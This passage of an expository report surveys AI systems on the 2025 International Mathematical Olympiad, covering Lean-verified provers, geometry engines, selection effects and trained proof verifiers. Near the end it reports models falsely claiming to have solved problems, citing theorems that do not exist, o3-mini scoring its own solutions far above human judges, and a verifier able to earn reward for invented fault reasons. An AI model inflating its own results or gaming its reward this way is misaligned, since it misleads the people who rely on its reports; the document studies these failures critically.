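Problems 1, 3 and 4 needed the heavy setting, in which the system explores a problem before trying to solve it. The model first proposes about 5,000 conjectures. For a problem about an unknown function, it might propose that the function never takes the same value twice, or that it always increases. The system then tries to prove or disprove each conjecture, and uses the proved ones to suggest more. After several days it has thousands of facts, from which it selects a few hundred for a final attempt at the whole problem. It favours those it rarely managed to prove, because these often turned out to be crucial. Lemmata had complained that AlphaProof skipped this kind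 of groundwork on problem 6 of 2024.

During training, the reward was 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for not writing lemmas first. Unlike AlphaProof's reward, it did not favour short proofs, which may be one reason for the 4,000-line files.

The method worked less well in combinatorics. On past IMO problems, Seed-Prover solved 72 of 85 in algebra but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics, and problem 1 of 2025 is a combinatorics problem. Even ByteDance's next system, Seed-Prover 1.5, took 16.5 hours to solve it, as Myers noted that December in a discussion opened by Zheng (2025), *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*. The problem also took people a long time. ByteDance's proof was public by 24 July, but Yizheng Zhu did not post a human-written one until 1 August, in von Raumer's discussion of the problem.

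### How Aristotle moves between prose and Lean

Aristotle's core is a tree search like AlphaProof's, but its model has over 200 billion parameters, compared with AlphaProof's 3 billion. The search takes a Lean file containing `sorry` and tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. The model generates reasoning in prose before each step and writes comments alongside the Lean code, which keep its earlier reasoning available later in the proof. If two sequences of steps lead to the same position, the search merges them. It can also try to prove the negation of a goal, and abandon the goal if this succeeds.

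A second component plans the proof. It writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas with very short proofs, and translates each lemma's statement into Lean. The system corrects any translation errors that Lean reports. The search then tries to prove the lemmas and the main theorem. If the search fails, the planner receives a list of the lemmas it did prove and writes new ones, either to fill in smaller steps or to try a different strategy. Harmonic ran many copies of this process at once and, between rounds, retrained the model on the search's attempts at the problem.

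The planner makes mistakes in both the informal proofs and the translations. These mistakes waste time but cannot make the final proof wrong, because Lean checks that the lemmas imply the theorem. Only the main statement has to match the official problem.

Problem 4 shows why the second check is useful. One of Aristotle's informal drafts included the false claim that a strictly decreasing sequence of positive integers must eventually become constant. A strictly decreasing sequence never repeats a value. The error came from mixing up three meanings of "decreasing". Aristotle kept the main idea and repaired the argument while writing it in Lean. A system that wrote only prose might have submitted the draft, leaving a marker to find the error and decide how many marks to deduct.

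In problem 5, the game between Alice and Bazza, Aristotle introduced a function that does not appear in the question, *f*(*k*) = *k*√2/(2*k* − 1). It gives a neat version of Alice's winning strategy. Suppose that Alice plays 0 until turn 2*k* − 1, and that the squares of Bazza's *k* − 1 numbers so far add up to *q*. The numbers themselves add up to at most √((*k* − 1)*q*). Alice wins by choosing a number above √(2*k* − *q*), because the sum of the squares then exceeds Bazza's next limit, 2*k*. There is room for such a number if

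√((*k* − 1)*q*) + √(2*k* − *q*) < *λ*(2*k* − 1).

The left-hand side is at most *k*√2 for every *q*, so Alice can win on that turn if *λ* > *f*(*k*). As *k* grows, *f*(*k*) approaches 1/√2, so Alice can eventually win for every *λ* above 1/√2. Aristotle first proved the bound with calculus, then found a more direct proof.

Aristotle's proof for problem 1 was less like a human's. People use the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious in a picture but awkward to state in Lean. Aristotle used derangements, rearrangements that leave nothing in its original place. The file has about 96,000 characters, roughly twice as many as the longest IMO solution Justin Asher found in an existing Lean collection. Myers still thought Harmonic's proofs were much more readable than AlphaProof's.

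### Geometry outside Lean

Both companies used separate programs for problem 2. ByteDance's Seed-Geometry and Harmonic's Yuclid follow the design of AlphaGeometry, which pairs a rule-based engine with a language model.

The main improvement was speed. ByteDance rewrote its engine in C++, which made it about 100 times faster than the Python program it was based on, and used it to generate 230 million practice problems in just over a week. Seed-Geometry solved 43 of a set of 50 past IMO problems, compared with 42 for AlphaGeometry 2. On an older set of 30, Yuclid's engine solved 17 without adding any points to the diagrams, compared with 14 for the original AlphaGeometry engine. *Introducing Yuclid+Newclid 3.0* credits Harmonic's geometry software with the success on problem 2 and releases the software as open source.

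These proofs have a gap that Lean would not allow. If points *A* and *B* lie on a circle through *C* and *D*, angles *CAD* and *CBD* are equal when *A* and *B* are on the same side of the line *CD*, but add up to 180° when they are on opposite sides. An engine can use its diagram to determine which case applies, whereas Lean requires a proof. As Wang Jingting explained in Zheng's discussion, a proof from such an engine shows only that the result holds if the points are arranged as in the diagram.

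This is rarely a serious flaw in an Olympiad proof, since human solutions often rely on a diagram in the same way. But Myers classifies such solutions as informal. Buzzard counts AlphaProof's 2024 result as three problems in Lean, not four. By that count, ByteDance solved three problems in Lean before the deadline and a fourth afterwards, and Harmonic solved four.

### Who wrote the statements and found the answers?

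At both companies, people wrote the formal statements, and neither company used the shared versions that Myers had posted on 16 July. ByteDance would have had to update its software to use them unchanged, because its proofs ran on Lean 4.14 and Myers supported nothing older than 4.21. Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, replied to Myers that there had been no official AI competition and therefore no official Lean statements, and suggested that the IMO organise this the following year. This does not explain why Harmonic wrote its own statements instead of using Myers's public ones.

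Harmonic published its Lean statements, including the one for problem 6 after Myers asked for it. Readers could therefore check whether a bad translation had made problem 6, which Harmonic did not solve, harder. They could not do this for the two problems DeepMind left unsolved in 2024. For the problems Harmonic solved, Bhavik Mehta, another Lean user, found that the theorems in the statement files did not match those in the solution files. Lean had checked the versions in the solution files, so readers need to compare those with the official problems.

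The four problems that the companies solved in Lean all asked for an answer as well as a proof. Myers asked whether Harmonic had run them in "easy mode", with the answer included. Achim said a separate system had proposed each answer, which then went into the formal statement. He said the prover received nothing else from that system. Achim and colleagues later described it as a language model with basic mathematical programming tools. At ByteDance, a general model called Seed1.6-Thinking proposed the answers before experts wrote the statements.

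So the provers worked in easy mode, but the companies' systems as a whole did not, provided nobody helped to choose the answers. It is plausible that nobody did, since Andy Jiang observed in Myers's discussion on 17 July that publicly available models were already finding the right answers to every problem except Problem 6, at least some of the time. Neither company said how many candidates its model proposed, or who or what chose among them. DeepMind, by contrast, had reported 500 candidates per problem and AlphaProof's success at refuting the wrong ones.

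The choice matters because an answer can be a large hint. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, including the number 6 anywhere in the prompt for problem 4 would basically be cheating. Any Lean statement that includes the answer to problem 4 contains that number. This is acceptable if the system found the answer, but not if a person picked it out of a list.

### What can 2 out of 7 mean for a formal proof?

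Checking a proof in Lean gives no partial marks, but ByteDance reported 2 points for problem 1. According to an English PDF of the announcement (ByteDance Seed, 2025), which is more specific than the web page, the system "only found the correct construction" during the contest.

The construction is the easier half of the problem. It shows that 0, 1 and 3 sunny lines are all possible:

- For 0, use the *n* vertical lines through the grid.
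- For 1, replace the last vertical line, which covers only the point (*n*, 1), with a sunny line through that point.
- For 3, cover the six points of the smallest grid with the lines through (1, 1) and (2, 2), through (1, 2) and (3, 1), and through (1, 3) and (2, 1). For each larger grid, add the diagonals that cover the remaining points.

The harder half is to prove that no other number is possible. A Lean proof of the construction alone would prove a smaller theorem, but the proof of the official problem would still contain a `sorry`. It would score nothing under the rules of the Grand Challenge or the 0-or-7 marking that Myers preferred.

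Someone must therefore have read the partial solution and judged it worth 2 points. ByteDance thanked the IMO committee for helping organise the scoring and said it had confirmed the final score with the committee before publishing it. It did not name the markers or publish the partial solution they saw. The file now available for problem 1 is the later, complete proof, which the IMO did not score, according to notes in the company's code repository (ByteDance Seed's *Seed-Prover 1.5*, 2025). Outsiders cannot tell whether the markers read Lean code, a prose version or both.

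The 2 points did not affect the medal level, because the four complete solutions were already worth 28, the silver threshold. They do affect comparisons with other systems, because one developer may submit unfinished work for marking while another submits only complete proofs.

A developer could avoid this by reporting complete Lean solutions separately from marks for partial work. It could also split a problem into several theorems, as the formal-imo benchmark allows, and use Lean to check each one. People would still have to decide in advance how many points each part was worth.

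### The extra axiom in Harmonic's proofs

Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* described the proofs as formally verified, so that they "did not require human checking". Lean users soon found that the solutions to problems 3 and 4 were an exception because they used `native_decide`, a tactic that compiles a calculation, runs it as an ordinary program and has Lean accept the result without checking it. The tactic relies on an axiom beyond Lean's usual three, so AlphaProof's final check in 2024 would have rejected these proofs.

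The calculations were trivial. One showed that 8 is divisible by 2 exactly three times, and another that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements. Meiburg, who worked on Aristotle, explained that the kernel could not evaluate most of them directly because of how Mathlib defines the functions involved. A person could prove the same facts another way.

Kim Morrison, a Lean user, reviewed every use of the tactic and thought all were correct. But two depended on the default value that Lean returns when a program looks up a list entry that might not exist, which Morrison called "not reassuring". Myers argued that a proof that needs this kind of review counts as an informal solution. Achim defended the tactic as powerful and rarely wrong, and said Harmonic could turn it off with little loss of performance.

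Morrison's review leaves little doubt that the proofs are sound, but Harmonic had said that no human checking was needed. If turning off the tactic made so little difference, Harmonic could have avoided the need for a human review by turning it off for these proofs.

### What the reader still has to trust

Readers who could not follow the mathematics in OpenAI's and DeepMind's proofs had to rely on markers whom neither company named. A Lean proof largely removes that dependence. The reader, or someone they trust, still has to check that the formal statement matches the official problem, but the statement is far shorter than a proof such as Harmonic's 96,000-character solution to problem 1.

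The four results are much more alike in what remains unverified. Readers must rely on the developers' statements about how long each system ran and whether anyone helped it, and no developer disclosed the total computation or every failed attempt. Neither ByteDance's confirmation from the IMO nor Lean verifies how the solutions were produced, since Dolinar had said that the IMO could not validate any company's methods and Lean checks only the finished file.

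The reported totals also combine different kinds of evidence. Of ByteDance's 30 points, 21 rest on Lean proofs, 7 on a geometry engine's proof and 2 on a human judgement about unfinished work. Of the 35 points that Harmonic's solutions would earn, 14 rest on Lean's kernel and usual axioms, 14 on Lean proofs that also needed Morrison's review, and 7 on a geometry engine.

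## What the 2025 scores could and could not show

By the end of July 2025, three developers had reported solutions worth 35 points and a fourth had reported 30. The best AI score the year before was 28. Terence Tao warned against comparing such totals with each other, with the contestants' scores or with the 2024 result unless the systems had worked under the same controlled conditions.

### Seven ways to change the exam

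In a Mastodon post, Tao argued that what an AI tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help it gets and on how people report the results, so a task is not simply within or beyond the ability of current AI. He listed seven ways a team leader could help the students, and most have a counterpart in the AI results.

| What the team leader does | AI results of 2024 and 2025 |
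|---|---|
| Gives students several days per problem | AlphaProof and ByteDance took days; Harmonic did not report its times |
| Rewrites the problems in an easier format | People wrote the Lean statements for AlphaProof, ByteDance and Harmonic |
| Allows computers, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet | The same three systems used Lean; DeepMind's 2025 model had a collection of solutions, perhaps only in training |
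| Lets all six students work together | OpenAI, DeepMind and Harmonic ran work in parallel |
| Steers students towards good approaches | DeepMind's 2025 model received general hints |
| Submits only the best of six solutions | OpenAI and DeepMind did not explain how their systems chose |
| Withdraws silently if no solution is good enough | Unknown |

Tao thought that a team which might not always reach bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold with some of these changes.

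The last row is the hardest to check. If ten developers each had a 10% chance of a gold-level score and published only if they succeeded, there would be a 65% chance of at least one announcement, and readers would not learn about the failed attempts.

Tao's argument implies that a difference between two totals may reflect the conditions the systems worked under rather than their ability, and that systems with equal totals may still differ greatly. Harmonic and DeepMind both scored 35 in 2025, but their systems differed in most rows of the table. The argument does not make any proof less valid.

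### What ten attempts are worth

Tao did not estimate how much each change would add to a score, but a short calculation gives an idea of how much selection could add. Suppose a system has a 0.3 probability of solving each of five problems in a single attempt and never solves the sixth. With one attempt at each, its expected score is 5 × 7 × 0.3 = 10.5 points, which is below the bronze threshold in every year since 2021.

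Now suppose the system makes ten independent attempts at each problem and always recognises a correct proof. It fails on a problem only if all ten attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.028. Its expected score is 5 × 7 × 0.972, or about 34 points. The chance of solving all five problems rises from 0.2% to 87%, although the system is no better at writing proofs.

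Lean's kernel can check whether a formal proof is correct. A system that writes proofs in prose has to choose which one to submit, and it will sometimes choose a wrong one. Suppose that 30% of its attempts are correct, and that it accepts 80% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones, then submits one of the accepted proofs at random. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 24 of the 30 correct proofs and 14 of the 70 wrong ones. The proof it submits therefore has a 63% chance of being correct, which gives an expected score of about 22 points and about a 10% chance of solving all five problems. Making a hundred attempts instead of ten would hardly help, because the proportion of accepted proofs that are correct would stay the same.

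The example also assumes that the five problems are equally hard for the system. If its chances were 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0, it would still average 10.5 points from single attempts, but ten attempts with perfect recognition would raise the average only to 18.6, largely because selection can't help with the two problems that the system never solves.

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on real competition problems. OpenAI's model o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem, and human judges marked them. Single attempts were correct 26% of the time. This rose to 36% when o4-mini marked its own proofs and submitted one that it rated highly, and to 47% when it compared the proofs in pairs in a tournament and submitted the winner. When the proofs were marked one by one, extra attempts stopped helping after about five, much as in the calculation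 above, but with the tournament they kept helping. On a larger set of 134 problems, the tournament added 17 percentage points.

Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of the four models they compared judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. OpenAI's o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of the other models' proofs. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included an admission of failure. If OpenAI's account of problem 6 is right, its experimental model was unusual in returning no answer.

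MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, used a similar tournament on the 2025 IMO problems. For each answer it submitted, a model wrote 32 proofs and selected one in a knockout. The best model, GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the contest, averaged 16 points, three short of bronze. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) report in *MathArena* that one judge looked through some of the unselected proofs and estimated that scores would have fallen below 10%, or about four points, without selection. This is one person's impression of a sample, but it suggests that selection accounted for most of the score.

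Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that, even with selection, the five public models MathArena had tested by August 2025 produced no completely correct solutions. Epoch AI, looking at the best of four runs, credited one of these models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with solving problem 3. Gemini averaged 5 out of 7 on that problem. Descriptions of the same model's performance on the same exam therefore depend on whether the writer reports the average or the best run.

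### One point or seven?

Kevin Buzzard called the 2025 results a "one point improvement" on 2024. His figure compares the scores with the gold threshold, which depends on how well the contestants do. DeepMind's 28 points in 2024 were one short of gold, and its 35 points in 2025 were exactly enough. But its raw score rose by seven points, the value of a complete extra solution.

That threshold could easily have been different. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* ranks contestants with 35 points 27th and those with 34 points 73rd, so 46 contestants had exactly 35. The Jury had to give gold to all of them or none, which meant 72 gold medals or at most 26. Of these, 72 was closer to the target of 53.5, a sixth of the 321 medals. The 72 golds went to 11.4% of contestants, the highest proportion since 1981.

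If ten more of the silver medallists had scored 35, the Jury would have had to choose between 82 gold medals and 26, and 26 would have been closer to the target. A Jury that followed the target strictly would then have set the threshold above 35, and the same AI solutions would have earned a silver-level score. The Jury faced a similar choice in 2024. Several of the rules that Myers has tested against past decisions would have produced 46 gold medals that year instead of 58, leaving AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 at least two points short of gold.

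The seven-point rise depends on the exam, though not on the Jury. According to the IMO, contestants earned 38% of the available marks in 2024 (about 16 points each) and 44% in 2025 (18.4 points), so the 2025 exam was probably easier, at least for people. *IMO 2025*, written by a volunteer grader, called an exact comparison of AI models essentially impossible because the exam changed so much from year to year.

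Medals are also hard to interpret because the problems that are hard for people are not always hard for AI systems. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* called medals "a fickle metric" for this reason. A system could earn gold because the problems most contestants couldn't solve happened to suit its strengths.

### Five easier problems and a brutal one

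In August 2025, Epoch AI argued that the gold-level scores revealed little about progress because the exam contained no problem of the right difficulty. It relied on Evan Chen's difficulty ratings for every IMO problem since 2000, in which 25 is medium, 40 is hard and 50 is "brutal". The table compares these ratings with MathArena's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model it tested that was available before the contest.

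| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Gemini 2.5 Pro, average out of 7 | OpenAI and DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics | 5 | 1.0 | 7 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 5.0 | 7 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 4.0 | 7 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0.0 | 0 |

The five solved problems were all rated 25 or less. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. In May 2025, Google had announced that Deep Think, the Gemini mode it later used for the IMO, had solved a problem rated 30 from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a national contest in the same format. Problem 6 was far harder than either, with a rating of 50 that only two other IMO problems since 2000 had received. A system that could only solve problems rated up to 25 and one that could solve problems rated up to 45 would probably both have scored 35, so the exam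 could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

This was bad luck, since only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or less. Epoch AI read the solutions and found that obvious approaches were mostly enough to solve the five problems. It would have learned more from a problem like one from 2024 that AlphaProof failed to solve. Chen rated that problem 35, and it seemed to require creativity. The public version of Deep Think got it wrong all six times Epoch AI tried it.

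The argument about the gap between 25 and 50 is convincing. The claim that AI could already solve problems as hard as the other five is weaker, because Chen's ratings measure difficulty for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on problem 3, the hardest of the five for people, and poorly on problem 1, the easiest. Specialised geometry programs could already solve problems like problem 2, but none of the six public language models MathArena tested averaged more than 0.3 points on it, even with 32 proofs to choose from. OpenAI's and DeepMind's solutions to problems 1 and 2 were therefore a larger advance for language models than Chen's ratings of 5 and 20 suggest.

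Before the contest, Epoch AI gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6, or find a creative solution to any problem. Two models then solved problem 3. This is arguably less surprising than the 5% implies, because Epoch AI had assumed that problem 3 would be hard and need a long proof, as it usually does. But Epoch AI had also said that a gold or silver score from a language model would mean that such models were getting better at proofs, and the 2025 scores met that standard.

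### Proofs without a checker

The argument that the result is important depends on how the models produced the proofs. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement by Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who said that the company had reached this level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but by improving general methods. Unlike AlphaProof, OpenAI's model had no program to check its proofs.

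Epoch AI found no gaps in either company's proofs and accepted that this was a real achievement, since each model had only one submission per problem. It considered this a gain in reliability that could matter well beyond mathematics, wherever experts can recognise good work but no program can check it.

A system whose submitted proofs were right 55% of the time would get all five right only about 5% of the time. A perfect result on five problems is therefore fairly good evidence that the system's submissions are right more than 55% of the time on problems of similar difficulty. This holds even if the system wrote a hundred drafts, provided it chose between them without human help, because choosing well is part of being reliable. The evidence would be weaker if developers had tested many systems and announced only the successful ones.

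It was harder to judge whether the methods were as general as Wei said. Davis and Marcus pointed out that neither company had explained why its system worked so much better than earlier ones, so there was little reason to assume the techniques would carry over to other problems. They thought the odd style of OpenAI's proofs suggested something other than a standard language model. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, the coordinator was a little suspicious that DeepMind's neat and unusual solution to problem 1 might owe something to an equivalent problem in its training data, but had no evidence of this.

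Two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, got the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems. They guided it through a multi-step procedure and, according to Davis and Marcus, gave it problem-specific hints on two of them. The hints make the result hard to compare with DeepMind's and OpenAI's. But together with the MathArena scores, the result suggests that part of the improvement came from extra computation and a better procedure, not from a fundamentally new model.

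### The missing price

Davis and Marcus asked both companies how much each problem had cost, including any specialist help with training. Neither company had disclosed this. Before the contest, Epoch AI had argued that AlphaProof's long runs mattered little because the most interesting question was whether an AI could solve the problems at all.

That is a good answer to the question of what machines can do, but it doesn't help someone compare two systems, because extra computation can allow extra attempts. In the example above, making ten attempts instead of one uses at least ten times as much computation and raises the same system's score from 10.5 to 34, if it always recognises a correct proof.

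Balunovic and colleagues, for example, reported such costs. They spent about $200 on 24 answers from GPT-5, or less than $10 for each answer that survived the tournament. Spending more did not guarantee a better result, since xAI's Grok 4 cost more than twice as much as GPT-5 and averaged only 5 points. Prices also fell quickly. By 2026, the software company Cline put the cost of a gold-level score, as marked by other language models, at 12 cents in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*.

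### What the scores said about research

The largest disagreement in 2025 was about what Olympiad scores implied for research mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that the result might come to look like "a moon-landing moment for AI". Davis and Marcus called this preposterous, since the result was a tie for 27th place in a school competition. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted that AI would produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Davis and Marcus wrote that this was "pure fantasy" because an AI system had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996.

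Mathematicians had more specific reasons for caution. Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he could not help the research mathematicians there. In Scientific American, Riehl described asking chatbots about current research. They were usually right about standard topics, but every model Riehl tried made the same subtle mistake at the edge of the field. Each answered as if a theory that holds for ordinary categories, a basic structure in modern algebra, also held for certain infinite-dimensional ones.

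In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Litt noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles for AI, but added that some or all of these might be solved soon.

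In November 2026, 16 months later, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI. By then AI had also solved several other famous problems and reportedly scored full marks on the 2026 Olympiad. Schmidt's deadline had passed only months earlier, and "pure fantasy" was badly wrong. Litt's more careful wording holds up better, since a proof could arrive within 16 months without having been clearly on the horizon.

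The sceptics were nevertheless right that solving five school-level problems in 2025 was not evidence that a system could work for months on an unsolved question. Riehl's tests also showed that models available at the time still made basic errors in research. But the sceptics were wrong to treat the lack of evidence as a guide to how fast AI would improve. Of the obstacles on Litt's list, the announcements were most relevant to unclear rewards, because OpenAI reported progress in training models on work that no program could check. That report was a better clue to what AI might do next than the 35-point score, although outsiders could not judge how much weight to give it.

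## 2025 to 2026: outside tests of natural-language proofs and automated marking

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their proofs in July 2025 but said little about how they had produced them. Academic groups had been testing publicly available models since March 2025, starting with the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and reported their judges' methods, their marking schemes and the cost of each run.

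### Eleven models on the US olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested the first models within hours of the problems' release and later brought the total to eleven. Each model attempted every problem four times, and all four attempts counted. The four judges had each been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from 2024, and two judges marked each solution independently.

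The USAMO does not publish marking schemes, so the judges wrote their own using solutions from an online forum, after checking those solutions. Problem 1 is to prove that, given positive integers *k* and *d*, all the digits of *n*<sup>*k*</sup> in base 2*n* are greater than *d* for every sufficiently large odd *n*. To find digit *i*, counting from 0 at the right, one takes the remainder when *n*<sup>*k*</sup> is divided by (2*n*)<sup>*i*+1</sup>, divides it by (2*n*)<sup>*i*</sup> and rounds down. The remainder is a multiple of *n*<sup>*i*+1</sup> and can't be 0 because *n* is odd, so it is at least *n*<sup>*i*+1</sup>. The digit is therefore at least *n*/2<sup>*i*</sup> rounded down, which exceeds *d* once *n* is large enough.

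The judges gave 1 point for a formula for the digits, 3 for rearranging it into a usable form, 2 for the bound and 1 for saying how large *n* must be. A solution lost the final point if it did not prove that *n*<sup>*k*</sup> has at most *k* digits. This matters because the bound gets weaker as *i* grows.

Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or less out of 42. Only one of their 168 solutions, an attempt at problem 1 by xAI's Grok 3, earned full marks. Price was a poor predictor of score. OpenAI's o1-pro cost $228 and averaged 1.2 points, while the May 2025 version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost $0.91 and averaged 12.6, the highest score. However, that version came out two months after the contest, so its developers could have trained it on the problems. Petrov and colleagues also could not fully anonymise the solutions they added later, so the judges knew more about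 this model than about the first ones.

The models almost always wrote that they had solved the problem, except in two attempts where OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could not produce a rigorous solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited theorems that the judges could not find. QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly worked out that the answer to problem 5 was all even numbers, but gave its final answer as 2. Petrov and colleagues blamed this on training that rewards a single final answer in a box.

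### Why public models missed bronze at the IMO

Some of the same researchers ran MathArena's best-of-32 test on the 2025 IMO. Two judges again marked each anonymised solution, using a scheme that MathArena's experts had written to resemble the official one.

| Model | USAMO 2025, no selection | IMO 2025, best of 32 | IMO cost for six answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Not tested | 16.0 | $54 |
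| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.3 | $108 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 7.0 | $56 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 6.0 | $26 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | 5.0 | $132 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 2.9 | $15 |

The best model available before the contest scored 13.3 points, short of the 19 needed for bronze, but within days OpenAI and DeepMind both reported scores of 35.

One reason for the difference is that developers had mostly trained models by rewarding correct final answers. Epoch AI notes that a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point at the IMO. Balunovic and colleagues found that many of Grok 4's first drafts contained little more than an answer. OpenAI, by contrast, had worked specifically on training its unreleased model to write proofs.

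Thinking time also mattered. According to Huang and Yang, Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request and nearly always used them all on a first draft. OpenAI's model could think for hours. Choosing among 32 drafts does not solve this problem if every draft ends too early.

### Solve, improve, check, repair, accept

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tried to get more out of the same public models by giving them more chances to find and repair mistakes. One model does all the work, with different instructions at each step:

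1. **Solve.** The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour first and tell it to present partial results that it can prove if it cannot finish.
2. **Improve.** The model reviews and extends its draft, with a fresh budget of reasoning tokens.
3. **Check.** The model, now acting as a verifier, goes through the solution line by line and lists the faults without correcting them. A critical error breaks the argument, such as concluding from *A* > *B* and *C* > *D* that *A* − *C* > *B* − *D*. A justification gap is a step that may be true but needs more support. An optional review removes false alarms from the list.
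4. **Repair.** The model revises the solution using the list, and the new version goes back to step 3.
5. **Accept.** The system accepts a solution that passes five checks, and rejects it if serious faults keep appearing.

With this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problems 1 to 5, and Grok 4 and GPT-5 later did the same. Huang and Yang offered the complete proofs as their main evidence, with no independent marking. They put the accuracy at about 85.7%, which corresponds to 36 of 42 points, but five complete solutions earn only 35 points, or 83.3%.

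None of the three models solved problem 6, the tiling problem. Gemini tried to prove that the obvious arrangement of 4,048 tiles was the best possible. Its proof relied on every tile lying entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another.

Davis and Marcus had pointed out that in the first version of the experiment, Huang and Yang told the model to try induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. Huang and Yang replied that such general advice only shortened the search, then removed it and obtained solutions to both problems without changing the code. The system therefore did not need the hints to solve the problems, but the runs without them used more computation, and Huang and Yang did not say how much more. The main idea of problem 1 is to reduce each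 triangle to a smaller one, which is close to induction, so that hint probably saved the model a good deal of searching.

The number of failed runs is harder to establish because the published logs are examples of successful runs. Yang and Huang's accompanying code, *IMO 2025 Problem Solver* (2025), starts ten copies of the procedure by default, and they recommend 10 to 20 for hard problems. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues estimated in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) that an IMO problem could take up to 100 runs and thousands of requests to the model.

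Better evidence came from MathArena, which ran the code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. Huang and Yang had released the code before the contest, so they could not have adjusted it to the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% without the procedure and 94.5% with it, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: training the marker

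Huang and Yang's verifier was an ordinary model following instructions. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to check proofs. It lists a proof's faults and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians first scored a sample of machine-written proofs. The verifier's reward for each proof was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the mathematicians' score and *s*′ was the verifier's.

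Under this reward, the verifier could earn full reward for giving 0 to a proof that deserved 0, even if it invented the reason. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its report. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. Because the ratings came from the meta-verifier, they are weaker evidence than an expert's would be.

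The verifier then trained the model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and its reward was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

The quality of the self-assessment depends on both its score and its reasons. If the reasons are sound, a correct proof that the model rates 1 earns the full reward of 1, and a worthless proof that it rates 0 earns 0.24. A worthless proof that the model rates 1 earns nothing, so the model gets more reward for admitting failure than for claiming success, though much less than for solving the problem.

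As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs without human help. It produced many reports on each proof and checked every report of a fault several times. A fault counted only if most of these checks confirmed it.

For the hardest contest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In each round, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight reports from the checks and wrote a revision for each pair, making 512 new proofs. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Dang and colleagues estimated that the maximum computation for one problem would cost about $3,000 at commercial prices.

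Shao and colleagues reported complete solutions to problems 1 to 5 of IMO 2025, worth 35 points. Unnamed mathematical experts assessed the proofs, and Shao and colleagues did not claim official marking. The paper appeared in November, four months after the problems and solutions became public, so its date cannot rule out that the model had seen them in training. But DeepSeek released the model, so anyone with enough computing power could test it on new problems. OpenAI and DeepMind had not released theirs in July.

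### IMO-Bench and its automated marker

DeepSeekMath-V2 used a model's marks for training and for selecting proofs. Other researchers wanted to use such marks to measure progress, since experts are expensive and slow. Petrov and colleagues tried this in *Proof or Bluff?*, giving three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked script. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, whereas the human judges had given them 0.9.

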